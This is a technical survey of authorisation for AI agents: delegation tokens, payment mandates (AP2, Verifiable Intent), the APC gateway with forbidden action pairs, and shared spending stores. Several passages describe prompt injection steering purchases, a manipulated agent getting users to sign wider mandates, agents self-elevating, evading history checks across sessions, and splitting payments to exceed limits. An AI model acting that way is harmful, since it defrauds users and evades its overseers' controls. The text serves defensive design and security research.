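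Their proposal of January 2025 builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth for signing in. A company such as Google acts as the *OpenID provider*, which confirms a user's identity to other services. The user signs in to the provider, registers the agent there, and gives it a credential made up of three tokens:

- The ID token, which the provider signs, identifies the user and is the same as in an everyday login.
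- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two (for example, by including their hashes) and states the agent's scope and when the grant expires.

The delegation token refers to a particular user and agent, so another agent can't attach it to its own identity. The token also shows the service that the caller is software and whom it is acting for. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) credit this line of work with extending OAuth from applications to agents, but they think a fixed token is too rigid for an agent whose circumstances change during a task.

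The design leaves some practical problems. An ordinary ID token names the user but contains no key for checking the user's signature, so the provider would also have to vouch for that key. South and colleagues acknowledge that users might have to sign in repeatedly to authorise an agent at each service, and that the provider could track the agent across services. Credentials that the agent shows directly to a service would reveal less to the provider, but they lack OpenID Connect's tested software for tasks such as revocation.

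Nine months later, Tobin South, the lead author of that proposal, edited the paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. South concludes that existing OAuth methods work well when one company runs the sign-in system, sets the policy and owns the tools, but fall short when an agent crosses company boundaries, keeps running after the user has left, or works for several people at once. When the user has left, South recommends a protocol that sends an approval request to the user's phone while the agent does other work.

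The paper also reports that in October 2025 many agents used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic had introduced a year earlier to connect language models to tools. The first version of MCP had no authentication, and its developers later adopted OAuth 2.1. A client program could register itself with an MCP server and receive an identifier without naming any developer or company. The identifier let the server recognise the client but did not show who was responsible for it.

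The resulting token covered only the connection between the client and the MCP server. The MCP server needed another credential to reach a service such as GitHub or Salesforce, and developers often arranged this in their own way. Companies including Microsoft and Okta were rolling out identity systems for agents, but these systems did not work well together. Agents that operated a web browser bypassed all of this by acting through the user's own screen, so the services they used could hardly distinguish them from the user.

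### A delegation chain across companies

*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) addresses delegation chains that cross company boundaries. For example, a person asks an agent to arrange a rental car, and the agent passes the job to a booking agent at another company, which contacts the rental service. The rental service has never dealt with the person or the first agent. It needs to know that the request originated with the person and that neither agent gave itself more authority than it received. It should be able to check this without contacting the person or either agent.

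In Hassan's design, as in the other signed chains, no link may have a wider scope or a later expiry than the one before it. Each link also has conditions, which must be at least as strict as those of the previous link. To avoid disputes over file patterns and wildcards, the service compares permissions character by character, so `booking:read` matches only `booking:read`.

The conditions can apply to the person who started the chain. In the worked example, that person must have been a customer for at least two years and have held their current credential for at least 90 days. If a mobile phone operator confirms this, the credential would be the SIM card. The operator signs a yes-or-no answer without revealing the dates.

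The person grants permission to read bookings, create bookings and authorise payments. The first agent drops the payment permission, raises the 90 days to 180 and brings the expiry forward by an hour. The rental service accepts the chain and would accept a booking but refuse a payment.

One of the draft's test cases shows why the service has to compare every neighbouring pair of links. The person grants only `booking:read`. The first agent gives the second both `booking:read` and `booking:create`, and the second passes on only `booking:read`. The last step narrows the scope, and the final scope is within the original grant, but Hassan still requires the service to refuse the chain. A service that compared only the last two links would accept it, and would also accept a chain in which the last agent kept the extra permission.

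The design has no way to revoke a grant, so an unwanted one lasts until it expires. In September 2026, the design was still an individual draft with a proof of concept by a single author. Nobody outside the project had reviewed it, and no organisation had adopted it.

### Holding authority and proving it

All these designs aim at the rule that a service should accept delegated authority only if the person delegating it can prove they have it. People can have authority and delegate it without such proof. If the company's director tells the bookkeeper by phone to approve bills of up to 1,000 euros, the bookkeeper has that authority and could, if the director agrees, hand part of it to a colleague, but neither of them could prove it to the payment service. The rule is still sensible, because the service can't distinguish this bookkeeper from one who invented the phone call.

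Someone can also present valid proof of authority they do not have. If the company dismisses the bookkeeper on Tuesday and withdraws the assistant's job, the assistant's token still passes the signature check until Friday. The service will accept it unless it receives notice that someone has revoked the grant. A thief can likewise use a stolen bearer token to prove a grant that was made to someone else.

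Every proof has to start from something the service accepts without proof. Under OAuth, this is the authorisation server's key, and in South and colleagues' proposal it is the OpenID provider. Hassan requires the service to get the key for the first link from a source its operator configured in advance, and forbids taking it from the request. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a chain with a new key and include that key in the request, and the service would use it to check the signature. But anyone who takes control of the configured source can make every service that relies on it accept false chains.

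Suppose the payment service receives a token that allows spending from account 17, correctly signed with a trusted key. The signature shows which company made the grant, but the service must check its own records to confirm that the company owns the account.

The law can also bind a principal who gave no authority. South and colleagues cite the doctrine of apparent authority from the American Law Institute's 2006 work on American law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Under this doctrine, a principal can be responsible for an agent's action if a reasonable outsider would think the agent had authority to take it. That belief must trace back to something the principal said or did, so an agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

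Suppose the company tells the cleaning firm that its assistant handles all cleaning orders but doesn't mention the 500-euro limit. The assistant then orders 600 euros' worth of work by e-mail. The payment service correctly enforces the limit and refuses to pay, but if the doctrine applies, the company still owes the firm 600 euros.

It is unclear how far courts will apply this doctrine to AI agents. South and colleagues discuss a case in which Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost because the chatbot was part of the company's own digital infrastructure. That dispute was about wrong information, not an agent's power to make a contract, so it supports the doctrine less than it supports the general idea that companies answer for their software.

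Outsiders who can check a grant rely less on appearances. South and colleagues compare this with the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted. Under the act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one skips it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of an error the procedure would have caught. If the cleaning firm had agreed to check the assistant's credential before accepting orders and then failed to, its claim to the 600 euros might be weaker.

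### Whose permissions count

A service that has verified the chain still has to decide which permissions apply. One possible rule is to take the intersection of the user's permissions and the agent's. If U is the set of requests that the user may make, A the set that the agent may make, and S the scope of the task, then the service allows

U ∩ A ∩ S.

Suppose the bookkeeper may read the payroll, but the company bars all its AI agents from reading it. The assistant then can't read the payroll, even for the bookkeeper. Now suppose the assistant may read board minutes because it also works for the directors, but the bookkeeper may not. The assistant then can't read the minutes for the bookkeeper. This second refusal prevents a confused deputy, since the bookkeeper could otherwise learn what the minutes say by asking the assistant for a summary.

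Surapani and colleagues describe both kinds of limit. A company may prohibit something its user asks for, and it may give an agent tools that a particular user has no right to use. OAuth fits the intersection rule fairly well, because its permission names limit only what an application may do for a user. Ibrahim and Li explain that the service itself decides what the user may do. A token with `documents:read` should therefore open only the documents its user can open.

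The other rule is to grant the agent its own permissions. The owner of each resource decides what the agent may do with it, regardless of the user's permissions. This suits a program that reconciles accounts every night with nobody signed in, and the program keeps working when the employee who set it up leaves. The agent can also do things that none of its users may do directly, such as calculate an average salary without showing anyone the individual salaries.

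Giving an agent its own permissions is risky because anyone who can instruct the agent can use them. If it can read the whole payroll, a user might persuade it to reveal individual salaries as well as the average. Separate grants also take work to maintain. Ibrahim and Li think it is impractical to list everything an agent may do and prefer to reuse existing rules, for example by letting an employee's assistant inherit the employee's access to documents.

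If an agent answers questions in a chat with ten employees using the permissions of whoever asks, it may show the other nine something they have no right to see. Limiting it to the permissions that all ten share avoids this, but a single new trainee could then leave it with almost none. South recommends that an agent's permissions match those of the people who will see its output, but reports that no widely used protocol supports agents shared by people with different rights.

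For an agent that works for one person at a time, the intersection seems the better default, because a mistake in one set of permissions can't give access by itself. Separate grants make more sense for unattended jobs, if few people can instruct the agent and its permissions are narrow.

### How a correct policy gets lost in translation

A user, a policy and a credential may describe the same grant differently. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The written policy correctly records the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential that grants a general permission to send mail. The mail service verifies the credential correctly and would let the agent send the summary, or anything else, to Bob.

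OAuth's short permission names make it easy to widen a grant when translating a policy into credentials. Suppose the user lets an agent send mail only to Alice. If the only available permission name is `mail:send`, the authorisation server cannot include the restriction to Alice. Let P be everything the approved policy allows, and E everything the credentials and checks together allow, described in the same terms as the policy. Zhou and Zhang require E ⊆ P. With `mail:send` alone, a message to Bob is in E but not in P, so the translation has widened the grant. If E covered only part of P, the agent might be unable to do some of its work, but the user's restrictions would still hold.

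The mail service could make the missing check if the credential contained Alice's address and a hash of the summary, and if the service were built to compare messages with them. A Rich Authorization Request could carry both values. Otherwise, a gateway between the agent and the mail service could compare each message with the policy before forwarding it.

South recommends gateways for older services that don't recognise agents. The gateway reads the agent's detailed token and exchanges it for the simple API key (a secret string that identifies a program) that the old service requires. The restrictions can be lost in this exchange because the key contains no information about Alice. The gateway therefore has to enforce them itself, keep the key from the agent and be the agent's only route to the service.

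Someone also has to work out which requests to a service correspond to the permissions in the policy. Hassan's draft can limit an agent to reading. By default, it counts GET web requests as reads and POST requests, which send data to a service, as actions with consequences. In a survey of a telecommunications catalogue, Hassan found that 57 of 138 POST operations had names suggesting that they only retrieve or check something. The default rule would prevent an agent limited to reading from using them. The owner of a service can correct this with a signed list that reclassifies its operations, but an error in the list could let the agent make changes. Hassan warns against treating the survey as an exact count, since some of its classifications followed a template.

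A tool update can also make the translation wrong after someone has checked it, as with the program that stores suppliers' bank details. Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool come with a description of what it can read, send and change. The enforcement point would compare this description with the policy. If a tool starts forwarding data to an outside service and its developer doesn't update the description, the agent's old permission will also let it send data to a company the user never approved.

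## Payment mandates that fix purpose and amount

Limits on payments are easier to write into a credential than limits on e-mail, because banks and shops already work with amounts, payees and dates. Two specifications use this to describe an agent's purchasing scope in unusual detail. Both call the credential a *mandate*, a signed statement of what an agent may buy for a person and within which limits.

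Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added purchases that an agent completes while the user is away. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and released it in March 2026. Both companies then contributed their specifications to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). A FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will review and develop them. Neither is a finished standard. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* says AP2 still has a pre-release version number, and Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) gives its status as draft 0.1.

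### SD-JWT: signed fields that can stay hidden

Both specifications use a format called SD-JWT, short for Selective Disclosure JSON Web Token. An ordinary JSON Web Token is a set of named fields with a signature, and whoever checks the signature sees every field. In an SD-JWT, the signer replaces each field that may need to stay hidden with

d = H(salt, name, value),

where H is a hash function and the salt is a fresh random string. The signature covers these hashes. The holder also receives the salts, names and values, and sends a service only the ones it wants to reveal. The service recomputes their hashes and looks for them among the signed ones. Without the salt, a curious service could hash the name of every shoe shop until one matched a hidden field.

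If a mandate allows two shops, the agent can show one shop its own entry without revealing that the other is also allowed. Hiding an entry can't widen the mandate, because under the rules in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, a shop is allowed only if the agent has revealed its entry. Hiding a price limit would widen it, but AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* doesn't list the amount among the fields an agent can hide separately.

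### The life of a mandate

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles: the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, a credential provider (such as a digital wallet) that supplies the user's means of payment, and the *trusted surface*, the screen on which the user approves the limits. No language model may run the trusted surface, and deterministic code must perform every check, even if the party responsible for the check also uses a model.

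If the user will be away at the moment of purchase, the process works as follows:

1. An issuer that the other parties already trust verifies the user in advance and signs a credential for the user's key.
2. The shopping agent turns the user's request into limits and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface displays the limits. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs two *open* mandates with the user's private key. The checkout mandate limits the shops and the goods, and the payment mandate limits the amount and the payee. Both contain the agent's public key, so they are holder-bound.
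4. The agent finds an offer, and the merchant signs the cart with its price.
5. The agent writes two *closed* mandates for that cart and signs them with its own private key. Each contains a hash of the signed cart and a hash of the open mandate it relies on.
6. The credential provider checks the open and closed payment mandates, including every limit. If a card network is involved, it does the same. The credential provider then releases a payment token for this purchase.
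7. The merchant checks the open and closed checkout mandates and compares the hash with its latest cart. Its payment processor checks that the token covers this cart and takes the payment.
8. The merchant signs a receipt for the order, and the processor signs one for the payment.

A user who is present can approve the finished cart instead. The trusted surface then signs the closed mandates directly, so open mandates are unnecessary.

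Verifiable Intent arranges the same process in three layers. The credential provider signs the first, which identifies the user's key and lasts about a year. The user's device signs the second, which contains the limits and the agent's key and lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent signs the third for one purchase, and it lasts about five minutes. The agent splits this last layer in two, so the payment network sees the payment details and the merchant sees the cart. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), which combines Verifiable Intent with a system for settling payments, makes settlement depend on a check of all three layers.

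AP2's chain resembles the signed chains of Niyikiza and Asor but is shorter. The specification does not cover a shopping agent that passes its mandate to a second agent.

### Buying a pair of running shoes

A runner asks her agent for running shoes at no more than 120 euros, from either of two shops, Arbor Sports and Bellweg Running. At 10:00 on Monday she approves the limits for 24 hours. With the keys, hashes and times written in words, her open payment mandate looks like this:

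```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "EUR", "max": 12000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": ["Arbor Sports", "Bellweg Running"] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "hash of the open checkout mandate" }
  ],
  "cnf": "the agent's public key",
  "exp": "Tuesday 10:00"
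}
```

The open checkout mandate names the same two shops and lists the item numbers of three shoes in her size, of which the agent may buy one pair. The agent then comes across four offers for shoes on that list:

| Shop | Total with delivery | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbor Sports | 114.90 euros | Monday 18:00 | Accepted |
| Bellweg Running | 122.90 euros | Monday 18:30 | Refused: 12290 is more than 12000 |
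| An outlet shop | 89.00 euros | Monday 19:00 | Refused: the shop is not on the list |
| Arbor Sports | 114.90 euros | Tuesday 11:00 | Refused: the mandate expired at 10:00 |

Bellweg's shoes cost 117 euros plus 5.90 for delivery, for a total of 122.90. The runner may have meant the 120-euro limit for the shoes alone, but AP2 applies it to the final amount. The credential provider checks the amount against the limit, because AP2 defines no price limit for the checkout mandate that the merchant checks. But the credential provider receives only a hash of the cart, so it would find nothing wrong if the agent wrote 119 euros in the closed payment mandate for Bellweg's cart. The payment processor would have to notice that a token for 119 euros doesn't cover a cart of 122.90.

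The outlet's offer is the cheapest, and the runner might have welcomed it. But because the outlet wants the sale, it has a motive to skip its own check of the checkout mandate. The payment mandate helps guard against this by also naming the shops, and the credential provider refuses to release a token for any other payee.

For the last offer, the service compares the expiry with its own clock. AP2 also defines an optional window for the payment date, but the service compares that window with a date the agent writes in the closed mandate. An agent could enter Monday's date on Tuesday, so the window can't replace the expiry. However, AP2 only recommends including an expiry.

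Even the number 12000 can be misread. AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but the example beside that definition gives it as 100.50. A developer who followed the example might write 120 for 120 euros, and a correct checker would then refuse any shoe above 1.20 euros. The opposite mistake could cost more, because a checker that read 12000 as whole euros would approve a purchase of 12,000 euros instead of 120.

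A second pair at 114.90 euros on Monday evening would pass the same comparisons, so someone also has to keep track of the first purchase.

### Checkable limits and stated purpose

Two programs will get the same result when they check whether 12290 exceeds 12000, whether a payee is on a list, or whether a time is before a deadline. But someone has to decide which products count as "running shoes". AP2's predefined limits for the checkout mandate cover only shops and item numbers, so the agent has to interpret the runner's request by choosing the three item numbers before she signs.

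After that, every item in the cart must match an entry in the mandate, so a cart with one of the listed pairs and some socks fails even at a total of 100 euros. Matching is harder when entries overlap. Suppose a mandate asks for one red or blue shirt and one blue or green shirt, and the cart contains a blue shirt and a red one. A program that assigns the blue shirt to the first entry can't match the red one to the second, so it wrongly refuses the cart. AP2 suggests a maximum-flow algorithm, which finds a complete assignment whenever one exists.

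The check doesn't interpret product titles, so it can't detect that one of the item numbers belongs to a hiking boot. The agent could also leave out the item list, and then any product up to 120 euros from the two shops would pass, including a jacket. AP2 allows but doesn't require a merchant to bring the user back to confirm a purchase when the request doesn't name a specific product.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes an older set of AP2 mandates, one of which contains a free-form goal, such as a particular model of running shoe in men's size 10. The signature prevents anyone from altering the goal, but a program still has to work out whether a cart fulfils it. Verifiable Intent explicitly separates the limits that software enforces, on amount, payee and merchant, from the product's name, brand, colour and size, which are only informational. Kroehl's *Agent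 Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, likewise gives each authorisation a list of permitted actions for services to check and a sentence about its purpose for audit logs.

AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit. They must define how to evaluate each one, and a service must refuse a mandate that contains a limit it doesn't recognise. A limit such as "comfortable for a marathon" would qualify only if someone turned it into a test that ordinary code can run. A language model could judge whether a product meets it, but the model would have to read the merchant's product description, which might contain a prompt injection.

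A purchase can also fail to meet its stated purpose after the payment is made. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling agents' purchases, gives the example of an order for a 100-watt USB-C part with a price ceiling of 60 dollars. The Verifiable Intent chain is valid, the merchant is approved and the price is within the ceiling, but the delivered part does not meet the specification. The proposal tests authority and performance separately, so the purchase passes the first test but fails the second.

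### What the signature proves

If the keys are safe and the trusted surface works correctly, the signature on an open mandate shows that the user approved these limits for this agent. It doesn't show that the agent then made a good purchase. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every shopping agent as a potential attacker, so it uses the limits to cap the damage an agent can do.

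Suppose Bellweg sells one of the listed pairs for 85 euros and Arbor sells another for 119.90. As *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* points out, the merchant writes the free text in its own offers, and the agent reads that text when it ranks them. If Arbor's description persuades the agent to choose the more expensive pair for no good reason, the runner pays 34.90 euros more than necessary, even though every signature is valid and the purchase stays within every limit. The loss is modest because she set a low limit and chose the shops herself. With a limit of 1,000 euros and no list of shops, equally valid signatures would protect her far less.

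The signature also doesn't show that the runner understood the screen. People approve things without reading them, and the signature looks the same either way. AP2 therefore goes too far in describing the verified mandates as usable evidence of what the user and the other parties saw.

The confirmation screen may also show something different from what the user signs. In an example in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent sends the user's wallet one object with the text for this screen and another with the mandate. The text gives a price of 150 dollars and the mandate gives the same amount as 15000 cents, but the agent prepares both. If a wallet showed the text without comparing it with the mandate, a manipulated agent could display a limit of 120 euros and get the user to sign a mandate for 1,200. AP2 requires the trusted surface to show the content of the mandate, which would prevent this,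 but a shop that later checks the signature can't see what was on the screen.

AP2's other arrangement needs no credential from an outside issuer, and its evidence of the user's approval is even weaker. The company that provides the agent shows the limits to the user on its own trusted surface and then signs the mandates with its own key, so the merchant has to trust the company's claim that the user approved anything. AP2 requires the company to keep this key away from the agent, because an agent that could use it could self-elevate by writing its own mandates.

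### Proof's Delegate Authority

Proof, a company that verifies people's identities online, offers a more general version of the same idea. In Proof's *Delegate Authority*, a person who has a verified digital credential uses it to create a new one for an agent. The new credential contains the agent's scope, which may include a spending cap, permitted payees or actions, a validity period, and the agent's identity.

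When the agent presents the credential, the service checks that it was signed with a key bound to the person's credential and that the person's credential traces back to Proof's root certificate. It also checks that the agent is the one named and that the action falls within the scope. In the shoe purchase, Arbor Sports would learn that a verified person had authorised this agent to spend up to 120 euros there before Tuesday at 10:00.

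Proof doesn't restrict the product to purchases. A parent could delegate authority over a child's records, for example, or a traveller could let an assistant make reservations. As a result, each application defines its own scope. AP2 specifies how to compare an amount with a limit and which party does it, but two services that accept Proof's credentials could interpret "120 euros" differently, one including delivery and the other excluding it. Proof mentions Verifiable Intent as one possible format for the scope, so the two can work together. The minting step has the same weakness as AP2's, because verifying the runner's identity doesn't show that she understood the limits she approved.

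Delegate Authority is in early access, and there appears to be no published independent analysis of its security.

### Adoption and security analyses

There is little evidence that people use these mandates. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), an August study, found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test. There is more support in specifications and company plans. The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for online shopping includes an AP2 extension, which takes effect only if the business advertises it and the shopping platform supports it too. When Mastercard released Verifiable Intent, The Paypers reported that the company planned to build it into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents, in the following months. In September, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reported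 that the three companies were also working to make agent payment protocols compatible.

Agents do buy things for real customers by other means. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 75 million transactions in 30 days for x402, a protocol that attaches a signed payment to a web request. The figure comes from x402 itself and doesn't measure how often anyone checks a mandate.

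Researchers have studied AP2's security more than its use. Aviv and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit, catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight high in at least one of five ways to deploy the protocol. They demonstrated attacks covering all eight, along with defences. They assumed that attackers can't forge signatures and that developers follow AP2's cryptographic rules, so the attacks rely on other methods, such as manipulated messages and tools that influence a purchase before anyone signs. Because the researchers used a test system they built themselves, the results show that the attacks can work but not how often they would succeed against a bank or a large shop.

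Jiang and colleagues looked for errors in the rules of AP2, x402 and two other payment protocols by modelling them in Tamarin, a program that tries to prove that a property holds in every possible run of a protocol, even if an attacker controls the network. If the property fails, Tamarin can produce a sequence of steps that violates it. Among other things, they checked whether a single credential could cause several payments. Of 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or served to calibrate the models, and 40 were new findings across all four protocols, not just AP2. The researchers confirmed ten of the new findings with working code or similar evidence. In many of these failures, each party's step is valid on its own, but together the steps produce a payment or delivery that doesn't match what the user authorised.

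## Limits that depend on what has already been done

Some limits depend on what an agent has already done. The runner's agent, for example, may buy a pair of shoes only if it hasn't already bought one. Or suppose the finance assistant may read the company's contracts and e-mail its suppliers. Each permission is reasonable, but the assistant could read one supplier's confidential prices and e-mail them to a competing supplier without exceeding either permission.

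*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), a system that routes every tool call through a gateway outside the model. At the start of a session, the gateway writes the scope, budgets and declared purpose into a signed record that the agents cannot change. It then checks each call against this record and against what the agents have already done in the session.

### Forbidden combinations

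A scope in APC consists of the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and a set X of pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope for the second agent's role:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

So delegation can only remove permissions or add prohibitions. Unlike in a chain of signed tokens, the gateway computes the new scope itself, so the delegating agent cannot write a wider one.

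If X pairs "read confidential data" with "send outside the company", the gateway refuses all outside e-mail from an agent that has read a confidential contract. The order doesn't matter, so the rule also blocks some harmless work. For example, an assistant that has e-mailed a supplier about a delivery can't read a contract later in the same session.

An agent could also get around forbidden pairs by reading the contract, copying it into another file, and sending that file through an internal channel. APC can therefore also forbid longer sequences, such as read, write, send internally. The gateway matches these steps in order, even if the agent takes unrelated steps between them.

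The budgets set six ceilings, including how often agents may delegate further, how many irreversible actions they may take, and how much computing they may use. The gateway can refuse a third transfer when the ceiling is two, as it did in one of Muruaga's tests, but it doesn't add up the amounts, and none of the six ceilings is set in euros.

Another ceiling limits the "blast radius", a score from 0 to 1 for the damage an agent could do through a resource. Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.14 for one user's calendar entry and 0.88 for a production database. By default, each delegation multiplies the ceiling by 0.7. If the assistant starts with a ceiling of 1, the second agent gets 0.7 and can't access the database, even if the database is in its scope. Whatever the assistant has already used up also counts against the second agent. Muruaga proves that under these rules, an agent can never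 reach more than the agent that delegated to it. The theorem doesn't limit what ten agents working side by side can do together, unless they all share one counter, because it only compares each agent with the one that delegated to it.

### What the proof about combinations covers

Muruaga's main theorem concerns outcomes that the policy prohibits, such as a data leak. It makes these assumptions:

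- Every prohibited outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types.
- X contains such a pair for every prohibited outcome.
- X stays the same throughout the session.
- The gateway decides on one action at a time.

If they all hold, no sequence of allowed actions can produce a prohibited outcome. An agent could produce one only by completing a pair in X, and the gateway would refuse the second action of that pair because the first would already be in the history.

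The proof is sound, but whoever writes X still has the hard task of thinking of every outcome worth prohibiting and assigning each tool the right action type. The declared purpose can also remove a pair from X before the session starts, as when the assistant's job is to send contracts to an outside lawyer and it needs to both read and send. The theorem then covers only the remaining pairs, so the assistant loses this protection on a task where it handles confidential text and outside mail together.

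The last assumption matters when agents work in parallel. If one agent asks to read a contract while another asks to send an email, and the gateway checks both requests before recording either, it allows both.

### How APC did in tests

Muruaga tested APC on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also used, and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has 400 attack tools. The InjecAgent and ASB tests checked only whether the gateway would block the attacker's call, given the earlier actions, and didn't depend on a model's decisions. For AgentDojo, Muruaga ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 609 combinations of a user task and an attack, and inserted the attacker's call after the model's first legitimate call. This shows what happens once an attack has fooled the model.

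| Test | Successful attacks without APC (%) | With APC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100 | 0 |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100 | 60.4 |
| ASB, disruptive attacks | 100 | 0 |
| ASB, stealthy attacks | 100 | 30.0 |
| AgentDojo, data or money sent out | 75–100 | 0 |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6 | 4.0 |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5 | 12.1 |

APC did best against attacks that need two steps. Each direct-harm attack that succeeded used a single permitted action for a bad purpose, which no record of earlier actions would reveal. APC leaves other software to check the details of a call, such as the payee's account number.

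The results also depend heavily on which pairs X contains. When Muruaga removed one pair, the success rate for data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0 to 39.9 per cent. The stealthy attacks that still succeeded on ASB used two data-export tools that were classified in the test as only writing data. On AgentDojo, 18 attacks succeeded. In 14, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. In the other four, X lacked the pair "read" and "delete".

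In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, APC lowered the completion rate for user tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the actions that required approval. Muruaga also compared APC with Progent, a system that checks individual tool calls against rules. Neither let any AgentDojo attack succeed, and the agent completed slightly more user tasks with Progent. The AgentDojo results therefore provide little evidence that tracking history works better than well-written rules for single calls.

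Muruaga also designed 24 attack variants against APC, and the gateway stopped 23. The other read data in one session and sent it in the next. APC keeps a separate history for each session, so anyone who can start a new session gets an empty history.

### Why a token cannot hold a total

A token's text doesn't change when its holder spends money. After a payment of 300 euros, the assistant's token still gives a limit of 500 euros, and so does every copy. If two agents each hold a valid 500-euro token from the assistant, they can spend 1,000 euros between them. A single agent can do the same with one token if it pays through two services that don't share their records.

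The assistant could give each agent 250 euros instead. That keeps the total at 500 euros, but one agent may run out while the other has money left, and someone still has to record what each has spent.

Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, combines a signed grant with a shared database, called the store. The grant fixes the scope, the expiry and the total. It gives the amount as a whole number together with its unit and number of decimal places, which avoids the confusion between euros and cents in AP2's example. The store records how much the agents have spent and reserved, so that

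remaining = total − spent − reserved.

A payment of 300 euros then goes through these steps:

1. **Reserve.** After the service has checked the scope, the store checks that the grant is valid, that this operation's identifier is new, and that at least 300 euros remain. It reserves the money and sets a deadline.
2. **Admit.** Just before the call to the bank, the store checks the deadline and the grant again. It then moves the 300 euros from reserved to spent, and the call goes out.
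3. **Reconcile.** The service records the result. If the payment never passed step 2, the store returns the money to the budget. If nobody can tell whether the bank paid, the money stays spent.

Suppose agents A and B share one grant of 500 euros, and the bank doesn't answer A's request:

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company registers the grant | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| A reserves 300 euros | 0 | 300 | 200 |
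| B asks for 300 euros and the store refuses | 0 | 300 | 200 |
| The store admits A's payment | 300 | 0 | 200 |
| The connection to the bank times out | 300 | 0 | 200 |

The store must perform the check and the reservation in step 1 as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, it could check both A's and B's requests against the same 500 euros before recording A's reservation. Both requests would pass, and the store would have reserved 600 euros. A database transaction prevents this by making B's request wait until the store has finished with A's, when only 200 euros remain.

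### A payment with an unknown outcome

The timeout could mean that the request never reached the bank, that the bank paid but its reply got lost, or that the bank is still processing the payment. If the store put the 300 euros back and the agent tried again, the company might pay twice. Schrock therefore has the service check what happened to the original operation and, if it can't find out, leave the money charged.

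This can lock up money that nobody spent. Under Schrock's rules, the store returns money only if the payment never got past step 2. Even if the bank later confirmed that it hadn't paid, the 300 euros would still count against this grant, and the company would have to issue a new grant to use the money.

A repeated request with the same identifier is easy to refuse, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent that meets a timeout may make a new plan. If it changes the details, splits the payment or uses a different tool, the new request no longer matches the old identifier. In the example, the agent could pay 200 of the 300 euros again as a part payment under a new identifier, and the store would accept it. The shared total would stop the agent from paying any more than that. To prevent the second payment as well, the payment service would have to recognise the invoice, for example by refusing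 to pay more than the invoice amount.

### Delegating part of a budget

Schrock treats delegation as a transfer from the parent's budget. If the assistant gives the second agent 200 euros, the store deducts them from the assistant's 500 before it registers the new grant. The assistant could give one agent the full 500, but the store would then refuse a grant to another agent because nothing would remain. The token chains lacked this safeguard.

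These limits work only if every service that accepts the grant uses the same store. Two separate stores would each allow the full 500 euros, and comparing their records afterwards would reveal the overspending too late to prevent it. A company that can't provide a shared store must restrict the grant to one service or accept a separate limit at each.

The design is at an early stage. In September 2026, it was an individual draft submitted to the IETF. Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, has a prototype that passes its own tests for overspending and for simultaneous delegation, but nobody has implemented the design independently.

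### Deciding at creation or at execution

These designs make part of the decision when the agent is created and part later, and people disagree about which part matters more. The argument for deciding at creation is that someone can review the scope before the agent does anything, and the agent can't use persuasion to get around it later. Muruaga applies this principle to the budgets and the declared purpose. The person who starts the session states the purpose in advance, and the model can't revise it.

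The opposing view is that a scope can become wrong between when it is granted and when an agent uses it. Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, states as an axiom that evaluation must occur at execution, not at issuance. Otherwise, if the company dismisses the cleaning firm on Monday, the second agent can still use its token on Tuesday to pay for a cancelled visit, a problem Bucci calls "ghost execution".

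Bucci would also have the service check whether the person behind the agent can still stop it. If the bookkeeper falls seriously ill, for example, control would pass to someone chosen in advance. The service would have to monitor users to infer their condition from signs such as presence and responsiveness, and Bucci leaves open who would have the authority to judge that condition.

A fixed ceiling with a fresh check at each action meets most of both demands. Let C be the set of requests allowed by the scope at creation, and Vₜ the set that current conditions allow at time t. The service allows a request only if it is in

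C ∩ Vₜ.

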